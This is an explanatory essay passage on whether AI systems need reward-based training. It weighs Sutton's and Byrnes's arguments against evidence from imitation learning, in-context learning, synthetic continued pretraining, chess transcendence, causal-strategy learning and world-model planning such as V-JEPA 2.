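An experiment on a small 9×9 Go board tests the idea more directly. One agent learned through RL alone, while others learned first from the games of 100 top players and then through RL with a KL penalty. The RL-only agent won 66% of its games against an agent with a weak penalty and 92% against one with a strong penalty. This suggests that the penalty causes much of the other agents' disadvantage, and Han and colleagues accept that without it, both routes could eventually reach the same policy. They argue that developers of language models can't drop the penalty because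 the models would start producing high-scoring gibberish, but some recent RL uses none.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recognize perpendicular vectors. RL alone raised its accuracy on new problems from 89% to 93%, while SFT followed by RL lowered it to 80%. The SFT examples contained answers without working, so the model learned to answer immediately and RL had no reasoning to improve. Examples that showed the working might have reduced accuracy less.

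Han and colleagues think RL from scratch is infeasible in ordinary language because there are roughly 40,000 possible tokens at each step. They propose starting with artificial tasks that have a tiny vocabulary, then transferring the learned reasoning to language. In related work, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a generator that writes programs in a Brainfuck-like language. Every string of symbols in this language is a valid program, so even random output runs and produces data.

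### How newer models handle unfamiliar languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) poses 80 programming problems in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck and a version of Befunge. The best models solve all 80 in Python. The models received full documentation for the obscure languages, but the best score in any of them was 11.2%, even when the models could revise their programs up to five times after seeing the results. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

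A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent could save files and run programs any number of times before submitting up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 had solved at most about 6% of the Brainfuck problems in the earlier test. It now solved 79 of 80, and every problem in the other three languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% across the four languages, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11%.

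The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, then tested the output and reused the parts that worked. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27. Weaker agents rarely found the strategy, and unlimited test runs barely helped the weakest of them. A written description of the strategy didn't help much either. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a small library of helper code based on the stronger agents' work, its score rose from 12 to 64.

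These results support part of the case for trial and error. Reading the manual was not enough, and running programs and seeing them fail seems to have made a large difference, although the two tests also differed in other ways. But the agents' weights stayed fixed, so they learned the languages without any reward-based training in those languages. This counts as RL under Silver and Sutton's broad definition, but not under one that requires reward to change the weights. Developers had already used RL to train the strongest of these models on other tasks, which may have taught them to use feedback well, so the results don't show what a model with no RL training could do. Sonnet's improvement also shows that demonstrations quickly become useful again once someone has made the discovery.

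### Does needing trials mean needing reward?

"Reward is enough" claims that reward is sufficient, which leaves open whether it is necessary. Someone could accept everything the paper claims about squirrels and still think that a system trained by prediction could acquire the same abilities.

It is also unclear how soon demonstrations run out. No text contains a proof of an unproved theorem, but many texts contain the methods mathematicians use to find proofs, and a new proof may combine old methods in a new way. Sutton treats mathematics as a separate case. He told Patel that a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions.

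People can often judge untried actions in the physical world too. An engineer can use laws learned from other structures to calculate whether a new bridge will stand. The calculation becomes less trustworthy as the design departs from tested ones, and at some point somebody has to build a prototype. The argument for trial and error is therefore most convincing in domains where no reliable predictions exist yet.

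Even in a domain that requires trial and error, a system could learn from its trials without reward. A chemist who mixes two compounds can use the result to improve a theory, whether or not it was the result they wanted. Much of the learning in Sutton's design works this way. He told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world by acting and seeing what happens, "not from reward," and that predicting reward is a small but crucial part of that model. Much of his objection to language models is about whose experience the data record. In his design, reward provides a way to decide what to do. A system that learned only by prediction would still need some way to choose its next experiment.

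### Do animals and children learn by imitation?

To support his view, Sutton told Patel that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, that imitation is not a basic animal learning process, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that no individual could work them all out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to more basic kinds of learning.

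Research on newborns supports Sutton. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported testing 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks of life. The infants were no more likely to make a gesture, such as sticking out the tongue, after seeing it than after seeing something else. Psychologists had long believed that babies this young copy such gestures.

Older children imitate a great deal, sometimes more than is useful. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box, and included some pointless steps. When the box was transparent, so that those steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them but the children still copied them. This habit makes sense if many useful techniques, such as those for making poisonous food safe, contain steps whose purpose the learner can't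 see.

Some animals combine copying with practice. A young zebra finch memorizes an adult's song, then practices for weeks until its own song is similar. A finch raised without a tutor sings abnormally. The adult's song gives the young bird a target, but the bird has to use trial and error to find the muscle movements that produce it. Sutton made a similar point about infants, who may want to make the sounds they hear but have no examples of the movements required.

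Black rats in Israeli pine forests live on seeds that they reach by stripping pine cones in a particular order. Joseph Terkel and colleagues found that adult rats from elsewhere hardly ever discovered the technique, even when hungry, while most pups raised by a mother who used it learned it. Pups could learn it by practicing on partly stripped cones, without copying her movements. They still learned by trial and error, but another animal's work had made the problem easy enough for them to solve.

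Sutton is probably right that trial and error is the more widespread process, but if the aim is to build systems that can do science, he is probably wrong to treat what people learn from one another as minor. Patel later argued similarly on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation can help models learn from real outcomes, even if it isn't enough on its own. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilization. However, a child who has copied a technique can go on to improve it, but Byrnes doubts that a model trained to copy people's current skills also acquires their ability to keep learning.

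## Can a model trained by imitation keep learning afterward?

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skills throughout use, with each gain building on earlier ones. People do it for decades. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what it learns in one conversation is gone by the next, unless the model or the software around it saves notes. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that training a model by imitation cannot make it a continual learner, even if the demonstrator is one.

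### Copying a learner

His main example is a deep Q-network, the kind of RL system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. In one of these games, Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network estimates the return from each move. Training compares this estimate with a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. Suppose the network estimates 2 points for a move, the move earns 1 point, and the estimate for the best next move is 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the better estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so training adjusts the weights to move the first estimate from 2 towards 3.7. After a million such updates, a network that began by moving at random can become a strong player.

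Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, is trained on records of this process to predict the Q-network's next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts. Byrnes thinks it could copy the Q-network's play at a stage included in those records. He does not think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies absent from them. For example, DeepMind's Q-network learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. Byrnes would not expect the transformer to discover this strategy if its records ended before the Q-network did so.

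The example involves two learning algorithms. One adjusts the transformer's weights to improve its predictions, and the other adjusts the Q-network's weights to improve its play. Once the transformer's weights are frozen, only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input, can change. It would have to use them to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in the Q-network.

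Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method no real computer could run, considers every program that could have produced the data and favors shorter ones. One of those programs is the Q-network together with its update rule, and with enough data the method would converge on it. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, limited to what a transformer with fixed weights can compute. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of updates produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

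He applies the same reasoning to people. A model might imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying introductory category theory. But he doubts that it can imitate the studying itself in a way that would extend to years of work in a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes does not conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation, since developers add RL. His argument doesn't imply that continual learning needs reward, because a system that kept updating its weights by training on its own outputs would meet his definition of a continual learner. He separately doubts that language models could develop new concepts this way.

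### Textbooks in the prompt

Another of Byrnes's thought experiments concerns in-context learning. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, along with everything that depends on it. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

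This is difficult because the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that keeps its direction, or reverses it, when the matrix multiplies it. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand that definition. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that made no sense in the first week may be clear in the fifth. The model's weights don't change, so for every token it writes, it has to start from unfamiliar words and work out eigenvectors again. Byrnes doesn't think the notes of the mathematicians who invented matrices would help either.

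If Byrnes is right, longer prompts won't produce continual learning, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested they might. Byrnes imagines sealing a group of brilliant people in a virtual world for a hundred years. He would expect them to emerge with entirely new sciences, but would not expect this of language models that could learn only within a long prompt.

### Can notes do the work of weights?

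A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a stack of layers. During that pass, each layer can use results from lower layers, at the current token and earlier ones, but not from higher layers. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out only about 100 steps that depend on one another in a pass, however long the prompt is.

Critics replied that chain of thought removes this limit. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so a conclusion from the last layer can be the starting point for another hundred steps. A model that writes 10,000 tokens could in principle take a million steps in sequence.

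Byrnes answered that the model has to understand its own notes within a single pass, just as it would a textbook. If no textbook can get it to understand eigenvectors that way, its notes can't either. Each pass also sends only its choice of token back to the bottom of the stack, and one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits.

One critic pointed to the key-value cache, where a transformer stores some of its activations from earlier tokens. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, the activations stored at the end of that explanation might represent the concept so well that later passes could use it much as they use knowledge in the weights. But the depth limit applies to the cache too. If the model needs 40 layers to arrive at a concept, only the layers above those can build on it.

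The same critic conceded that current models are bad at this and that pretraining may not teach it, but suggested that RL could. A model rewarded for succeeding at very long tasks might learn to write explanations that its own lower layers can absorb quickly, to try several versions, and to notice when it has failed to understand something. Byrnes rejects this too, because he thinks no training method, including RLVR, can teach a model with frozen weights to do what millions of weight updates would do.

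The depth limit comes from the transformer architecture, however developers train the model, so this part of the argument isn't specific to imitation. A recurrent network, which rewrites a memory at every step, could avoid the limit. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a huge memory could imitate another learner in principle, but he doubts that training would find such a solution or that anyone could afford to run it.

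For transformers, much depends on how many layers a new concept takes up. A deep model has room to stack many concepts if a good explanation can make each one available within a few layers, but very few if each takes dozens. The linear algebra experiment would help settle this, but Byrnes knew of nobody who had run it.

Another critic worried that the same reasoning, applied ten years ago, would have ruled out models that can do a programmer's eight-hour tasks, since those tasks include getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he could describe many future successes as recombination too.

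### Experiments on learning to learn

Some experiments show a kind of learning inside a forward pass. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified transformer layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the small problem of inferring a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Byrnes accepts this result and thinks a model might imitate what a person learns in a minute, because people can't develop many new concepts in that time.

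Byrnes disputes the evidence from algorithm distillation, a method that Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022. They recorded RL agents improving at simple tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a small room, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from long stretches of these records. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved by trial and error when the goal was in a new place. Byrnes objects that the new tasks were too simple and too similar to the old ones. A transformer could do well by learning one routine, which is to search the room and then keep returning to the place that gave a reward.

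*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* tried to avoid this problem by scrambling the observations and actions in the records, so that the transformer couldn't rely on a fixed routine. In one of its graphs, the transformer improves far faster than the RL agent it imitates. The critic who cited the graph eventually agreed with Byrnes that the graph proved little, because the transformer had probably also trained on records from later, when the agent was already playing well. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 attempts to defeat an opponent in a video game, then using the friend's strategy to win on the second attempt. The critic still saw some evidence in the transformer's results on quite different tasks, but Byrnes thought those comparisons were too weak to interpret.

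OmniRL, a later system trained on many artificially generated tasks, also adapts to unfamiliar games without changing its weights. But it does not outperform good RL agents trained on each game separately.

Byrnes proposes a more direct test, in which researchers could end the records before the RL agent finishes improving, then see whether the transformer improves beyond anything in them. One reader tried something similar on a very small scale. He trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines, using runs of 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning through step 100. However, that algorithm only has to remember how often it has tried each machine and each machine's average payout. An imitator can easily track that much, whereas a Q-network's learning is spread across all of its weights.

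### Models that have read nothing recent

The closest thing to a linear algebra experiment is a language model trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models of this kind could learn Python, which first appeared in 1991, from a few example functions in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than otherwise identical models trained on the web, though they improved slightly with size. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs or small changes to one of the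 examples. In the best one, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This agrees with Byrnes's prediction but tests it only weakly. The model is small by current standards, and it was given examples instead of a textbook. Its training text was also poor, because software had to transcribe it from paper. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, training on uncorrected transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Some later text also got through their filters, so the model has a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

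Such leaks matter because a model can only discover what it hasn't read. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, which measures how surprising a description of each event is to the models and whether they can recall the event. Surprise begins to rise around the models' cutoff dates, as it should.

Changing the weights seems to accomplish more. *talkie-1930-coder* fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model on 100,000 records of software engineering by AI agents. The model then fixed an average of 20 out of 446 problems from real software projects (4.48%) over five runs. That score is low, but fixing a bug in a large program is much harder than writing one line. The result does not cleanly compare changing weights with prompting, because 100,000 worked examples contain far more information than a handful in a prompt.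 The fine-tuning used only imitation, although the agents that produced the records may have learned through RL.

Researchers also want to know whether such a model could make a discovery that came after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. One attempt at old-text physics, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, starts with a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then adds further training on physics texts, followed by SFT and then RL. Because its training includes RL, a discovery by such a model would not show whether prediction alone could have made it.

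### Updating the weights without reward

Developers can update a model's weights after imitation training without using reward. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* surveys several ways to do this. The simplest is to have the model write out the implications of new material, then train it on that writing with the ordinary next-token loss.

Another is context distillation. The model first answers questions with a document in its prompt. Training then adjusts the weights so that it gives the same answers without the document, by reducing:

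KL divergence between p(answer | document, question) and p(answer | question)

The model with the document acts as the teacher, and the model without it is the student. At each position, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, which gives the student much more guidance than a single score would.

Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, makes such updates nearly instant. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical correction is the product of two thin matrices containing 65,536 numbers in total. Sakana trained a second network to read a document and output the correction directly, so a new document doesn't need its own training run.

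Some companies do use reward for this kind of update. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has used RL on data from real users to update its model as often as every five hours.

As Byrnes's argument implies, context distillation and Doc-to-LoRA are limited by what the model can already work out with the document in front of it. They move that understanding into the weights, so a model that can't follow a textbook gains little from them. Ordinary training on the textbook and related writing does not have this limitation, and the next section covers how much a model can learn that way in a documented field.

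A new field has no textbook, so the model would have to train on its own ideas, and it would learn its mistakes along with its discoveries unless something separated them. If a program keeps only the notes that led to a correct solution, training on those notes is rejection fine-tuning, a form of RL. Experiments can also expose mistakes, and a model can learn from their results without reward, as a chemist learns from mixing two compounds. So the updates don't require reward, but a model that learns from its own conclusions needs some way to find out which ones are wrong.

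"What are the real problems of continual learning?" identifies cumulative learning, in which each skill makes the next one easier to learn, as the weakest area for current language models. Models often learn a new task within a prompt, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge beyond the prompt. The obstacle may be partly practical, because updating a large model often or keeping a different version for every user is expensive. "Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?" argues that continual learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume.

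### Forgetting

Training a network on one task can also destroy its ability to do another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The problem is less severe in large pretrained models. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

RL seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two using language models and a robot-control model. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new and original policies, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in experiments with a language model.

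The reason is that a new task often has many acceptable answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. The smallest change that removes the errors makes B 75% likely and C 25%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original model. RL starts from the model's own attempts, so it reinforces B more often than C. Even if the model always chose B after training, the divergence would be only 1.20. But if the examples for SFT happen to use C every time, the model has to move much further, to a divergence of 2.30.

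In this example, learning from answers it already tends to give protects the model from forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found evidence for this explanation. In the image experiment, they built SFT examples that were correct but as close as possible to the original model's behavior. Training on these examples caused even less forgetting than RL. They also found that RL without negative weights on failures still caused little forgetting, as long as the attempts came from the current model.

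A 2026 follow-up by Shenfeld and colleagues, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gets much of this benefit without reward. The model writes its own answers, and a copy of the model with an expert's demonstration in its prompt provides the target probabilities for each token. In their experiments, this taught new skills better than SFT and caused substantially less forgetting. On-policy training therefore seems valuable for continual learning, but it does not have to be RL.

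### New concepts and new mathematics

Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra rests on a broader claim that language models are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. At the time, he thought mathematicians agreed that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) similarly argues that generative AI has mastered finding patterns and is rapidly mastering formal proof, but has no mechanism for producing new explanatory hypotheses. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had very little observational data to extract a pattern from.

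The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the hardest evidence to reconcile with this view. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web, they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. Another manuscript extends what mathematicians know about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie.

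Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

If the main results hold up, they show that models can do more than reproduce known mathematics, which Byrnes never denied. But a proof can settle an old question using only existing concepts, whereas a new concept, such as the matrix, can turn out to be useful far beyond the problems that first led to it. Checking the proofs will take mathematicians less time than finding out whether any ideas in the manuscripts are useful elsewhere.

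The manuscripts could still be evidence against the strongest version of Byrnes's claim, that a model can fluently use only concepts already in its weights. Long proofs usually introduce new definitions and build on them for many pages. If the model did this with fixed weights, it handled at least some new and interconnected material in context. Byrnes could reply that the new definitions are close variants of familiar ones, and specialists would have to judge that case by case.

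None of this shows how much prediction and reward each contribute. OpenAI's reasoning models learn from both, since they are pretrained on a great deal of human mathematics before RL. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give the same problems to a base model that had never received RL, with just as much computing power to search for proofs.

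## How far can prediction without reward go?

Models trained only to predict have learned the contents of obscure books, beaten the chess players they copied, run experiments on unfamiliar systems, and guided robot arms in laboratories that were not in their training data. These results are the main evidence that a system can learn a new domain without reward. They depend on conditions, such as varied demonstrators or a picture of the goal, that are easier to meet in some domains than in others.

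### Learning a documented field from a few texts

The obvious way to teach a model a field that people have written about is to continue next-token training on the field's texts. Developers have done this for medicine, law and mathematics, using between about 15 billion and several hundred billion tokens. This method works badly when a field has only a few books. A model learns linear algebra from lecture notes, forum answers and programs that present the same ideas in many ways, but a single textbook may state each idea only once.

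*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) proposes expanding a small corpus into a large one before training on it. The fullest account is in Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). The corpus was 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each text, GPT-4 listed the important people, things and concepts, then wrote passages about how two or three of them were related, producing 455 million tokens in all. Yang then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on these passages, mixing in general text to limit forgetting.

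The test was 4,609 questions about the books, with four options each:

| Model | Access to the books during the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before the training | None | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B after the training | None | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B before the training | Search | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after the training | Search | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
| GPT-4 | The whole text | 86.09% |

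Training on the synthetic relational passages gave the model about 80% of the improvement that searching the books would have. Training on paraphrases helped much less, and training on the original texts alone made the model worse. Each doubling of the relational passages added roughly the same number of percentage points.

GPT-4 is stronger than the student, Llama 3 8B, so the student might have learned from GPT-4's general ability instead of from the books. To check this, Yang had a model about as strong as the student write the passages. Accuracy rose at the same rate from a lower starting point, and the student still outscored GPT-4 answering from memory. Developers had trained both writing models on human preferences, so the experiment was not entirely free of reward, but that reward was unrelated to these books.

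Rewriting a book can help a model learn relations that the book only implies. Suppose one page relates A to B and another relates B to C. A model trained on the book may learn both links without learning how A relates to C, and the synthetic text states that relation explicitly. In Yang's mathematical model, the gains level off once the synthetic text has covered every link that follows from the original ones. The method therefore makes a field's implications easier to learn but cannot supply facts that the texts don't imply. It can also add errors. In a sample of 150 synthetic sentences, about half were subjective, and the source supported 94% of the rest. Yang expects more mistakes with harder material, such as research papers.

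The thesis also tests whether a model can improve its own pretraining without help from a stronger model. The method finds related documents in the pretraining data, such as a paper and the code that implements it, and trains the model to write one when given the other. The model then writes new documents for the next round of pretraining. One test started with 10 billion tokens of real text and enough computing power to train on 200 billion. A model trained repeatedly on the real text averaged 47.7% on six question-answering benchmarks. Adding synthetic documents raised the average to 50.0%, while using 20 times as much real text raised it to 53.2%. The synthetic documents therefore provided about 42% of the improvement that the extra real text did.

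### Beating the demonstrators

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained by imitation can outperform the people it copies. The study trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The training data did not include the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500.

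The first two models played at a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move, although a more detailed analysis in the paper puts the first at about 1450. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the available points. The third model did not play better than the players in its data.

A model that imitates players can outscore them through a kind of majority vote. Suppose three players face the same three positions. Each finds the right move in two of them and blunders in the third, but no two players blunder in the same position. A model that copies them perfectly gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in each position, so it also averages two out of three if it samples moves from those probabilities. If it always picks the most probable move, it scores three out of three.

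A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly the model favors its most probable move. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they sum to one. In the example, the right move has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1, 80% at 0.5, and 99.9% at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their idealized assumptions, a model needs a low temperature to outscore its best demonstrator, because exact imitation earns only the average of the demonstrators' scores.

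The demonstrators' errors also have to differ. If all three players had made the same blunder in a position, the vote would have chosen it too. Shared errors may be why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher rating limit. Lowering the temperature also helped much more in some positions than in others, as one would expect if amateurs play reasonably until they make a serious blunder.

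AlphaGo Zero improved on human players differently, by going beyond what any of them knew. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. But it does show that a field's combined knowledge can exceed that of its best practitioner. By the same mechanism, a model that imitates many doctors who make different mistakes could outperform each of them without any reward.

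### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A common objection to passive learning is that it can teach correlations but not causes. A system might observe that barometers fall before storms, but someone has to move the needle to learn that doing so doesn't bring rain. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a system could learn to do such experiments by imitating someone else's.

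The simplest environment had five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed in every episode. A demonstrator first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and it used what it had learned to choose the best action. A transformer was trained to predict the demonstrator's actions, without reward.

D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the test D was the main way to influence E. The transformer performed its own experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn nearly the highest possible reward. The reward served only to measure performance. The transformer's choices were closer to the ideal ones than those made by simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value, or by methods based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it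 also learned to test only the variables that a cue marked as relevant, including combinations it had never seen tested.

Lampinen and colleagues then used a harder task with images. The system could change the color, shape or texture of objects to discover which feature mattered in that episode. It learned to do this more readily when training also had it predict explanations, such as a statement that the shape had made an object correct. They gave a similar task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. Chinchilla saw four examples in which only two of the features mattered. It could then work out that the third feature mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

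These results answer the strongest form of the objection. Records of experiments contain causal information that a system can learn by reading them, without performing the experiments itself. The system still has to intervene on a new network, because observation alone would not reveal the links.

But the environments were much simpler than real science. Someone had already identified the variables, there were few possible experiments, and the causal relationships had no loops. The demonstrator also used a good strategy every time. The transformer learned to apply a known experimental method to new cases, which is most of what many working scientists do, but it did not have to invent one. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with active training to develop more robust strategies.

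### Planning with a learned world model

LeCun has compared RL to the cherry on a cake made mostly of self-supervised learning. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes that a system should learn a world model largely by observation, then search for actions with a low predicted cost, a measure of how far an outcome is from the goal. He has recommended using RL only when a plan doesn't have the predicted result, to correct the world model or the estimate of future costs.

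In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested much of this program on robots. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the model predicted a representation of those parts, a list of numbers summarizing their content. A representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, which the model would have to guess if it predicted every pixel. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

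A network trained this way can make every prediction correct without learning anything useful, by giving every video the same representation. Assran and colleagues prevent this by taking the target representations from a slowly updated copy of the network, which the loss does not adjust directly.

Internet video doesn't record movements in a form that a robot can use. The team therefore froze the video network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which contained no rewards or task labels. The second network predicts the next representation from the current representation and the arm's movement.

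The robot then receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place, and repeats the following loop:

1. The video network converts the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. The planner samples many possible movements, and the world model predicts the representation that would follow each one.
3. The planner measures the distance between each prediction and the goal. It then samples new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
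4. The robot makes the best movement found, takes a new image and starts again.

In the six-square game, a planner given a picture of the counter on square 6 would find that four moves to the right lead to a predicted picture that matches it. It would make the first move, look at the board and plan again. It could do this without ever having received the 10 points.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It reached the target position in every trial. On average, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed a cup in 80% and a box in 65%. For the pick-and-place task, people supplied pictures of intermediate steps to break the problem into shorter ones. The system took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, and its performance depended on the camera's position. The results show that learning without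 reward can transfer to new surroundings, but these tasks are much simpler than mastering a new field.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop world models. In 2026, he and several colleagues released LeWorldModel, which has only about 15 million parameters and learns representations and predictions together, directly from images. They tested it mainly on simple simulated control tasks, so the results are stronger evidence that the method can work with little compute than that it can handle complicated domains.

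### Is planning a form of RL?

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so choosing actions to minimize total cost is mathematically the same problem as choosing them to maximize return. Many researchers count all planning with a world model as model-based RL, which would include V-JEPA 2's planning for the robot arm.

By the narrower definition, which requires training, it does not, because the cost is used only to select a movement. If the robot receives a different goal picture, the same network can plan for it immediately, and pursuing the previous goal has not changed its weights.

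Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns a world model by prediction, but its model predicts rewards as well as future situations. Dreamer then trains a policy with RL on sequences that the model generates, each about 15 steps long in the third version. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return after each sequence ends. In 2023, the third version became the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. It received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond.

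Dreamer does most of its computation during training, so afterward it can act quickly and work toward rewards far beyond the 15 steps it imagines. V-JEPA 2 has to search again before each movement and can plan only a short way ahead. LeCun's full design would address this with a trainable critic that predicts future costs, much like Dreamer's critic. So planning is an alternative to reward-based training for short tasks, but longer tasks may still need some of that training.

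Both approaches still need an objective. A planner also searches for whatever actions its model predicts will succeed, including ones that look good only because the model is wrong. Replanning after each step corrects some of these mistakes, as long as the first mistake does no lasting harm.

### Where imitation breaks down

A system that imitates actions without planning can get into situations its demonstrators never faced. Suppose a car learns to drive by copying an expert and makes an error in 1% of steps. After an error, it may be halfway out of its lane, where the expert never was, so its next action is likely to be bad too.

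Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed this problem in 2010. If the error rate on the expert's own situations is ε and a task lasts T steps, the expected number of bad steps can grow with εT². For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, their bound is 25 bad steps. A car that never recovers from its first error averages 10.9, while one that always recovers at once averages 0.5, which is εT. Doubling the length of the drive raises these averages to 37.2 and 1.

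LeCun makes a related argument against language models. If each token has an independent 1% chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, only 61% of 50-token answers stay on course, and almost no long ones do. But errors in text are often recoverable. A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning, especially if its training data include people doing so.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the squared growth itself in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Ross and Bagnell's calculation takes the error rate per step as given. However, the usual prediction loss adds up over every step of a demonstration, so longer demonstrations also give the learner more to correct. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner is choosing among a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. The chance of departing from the expert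 anywhere in an attempt is then at most about:

log(number of policies) / number of demonstrations

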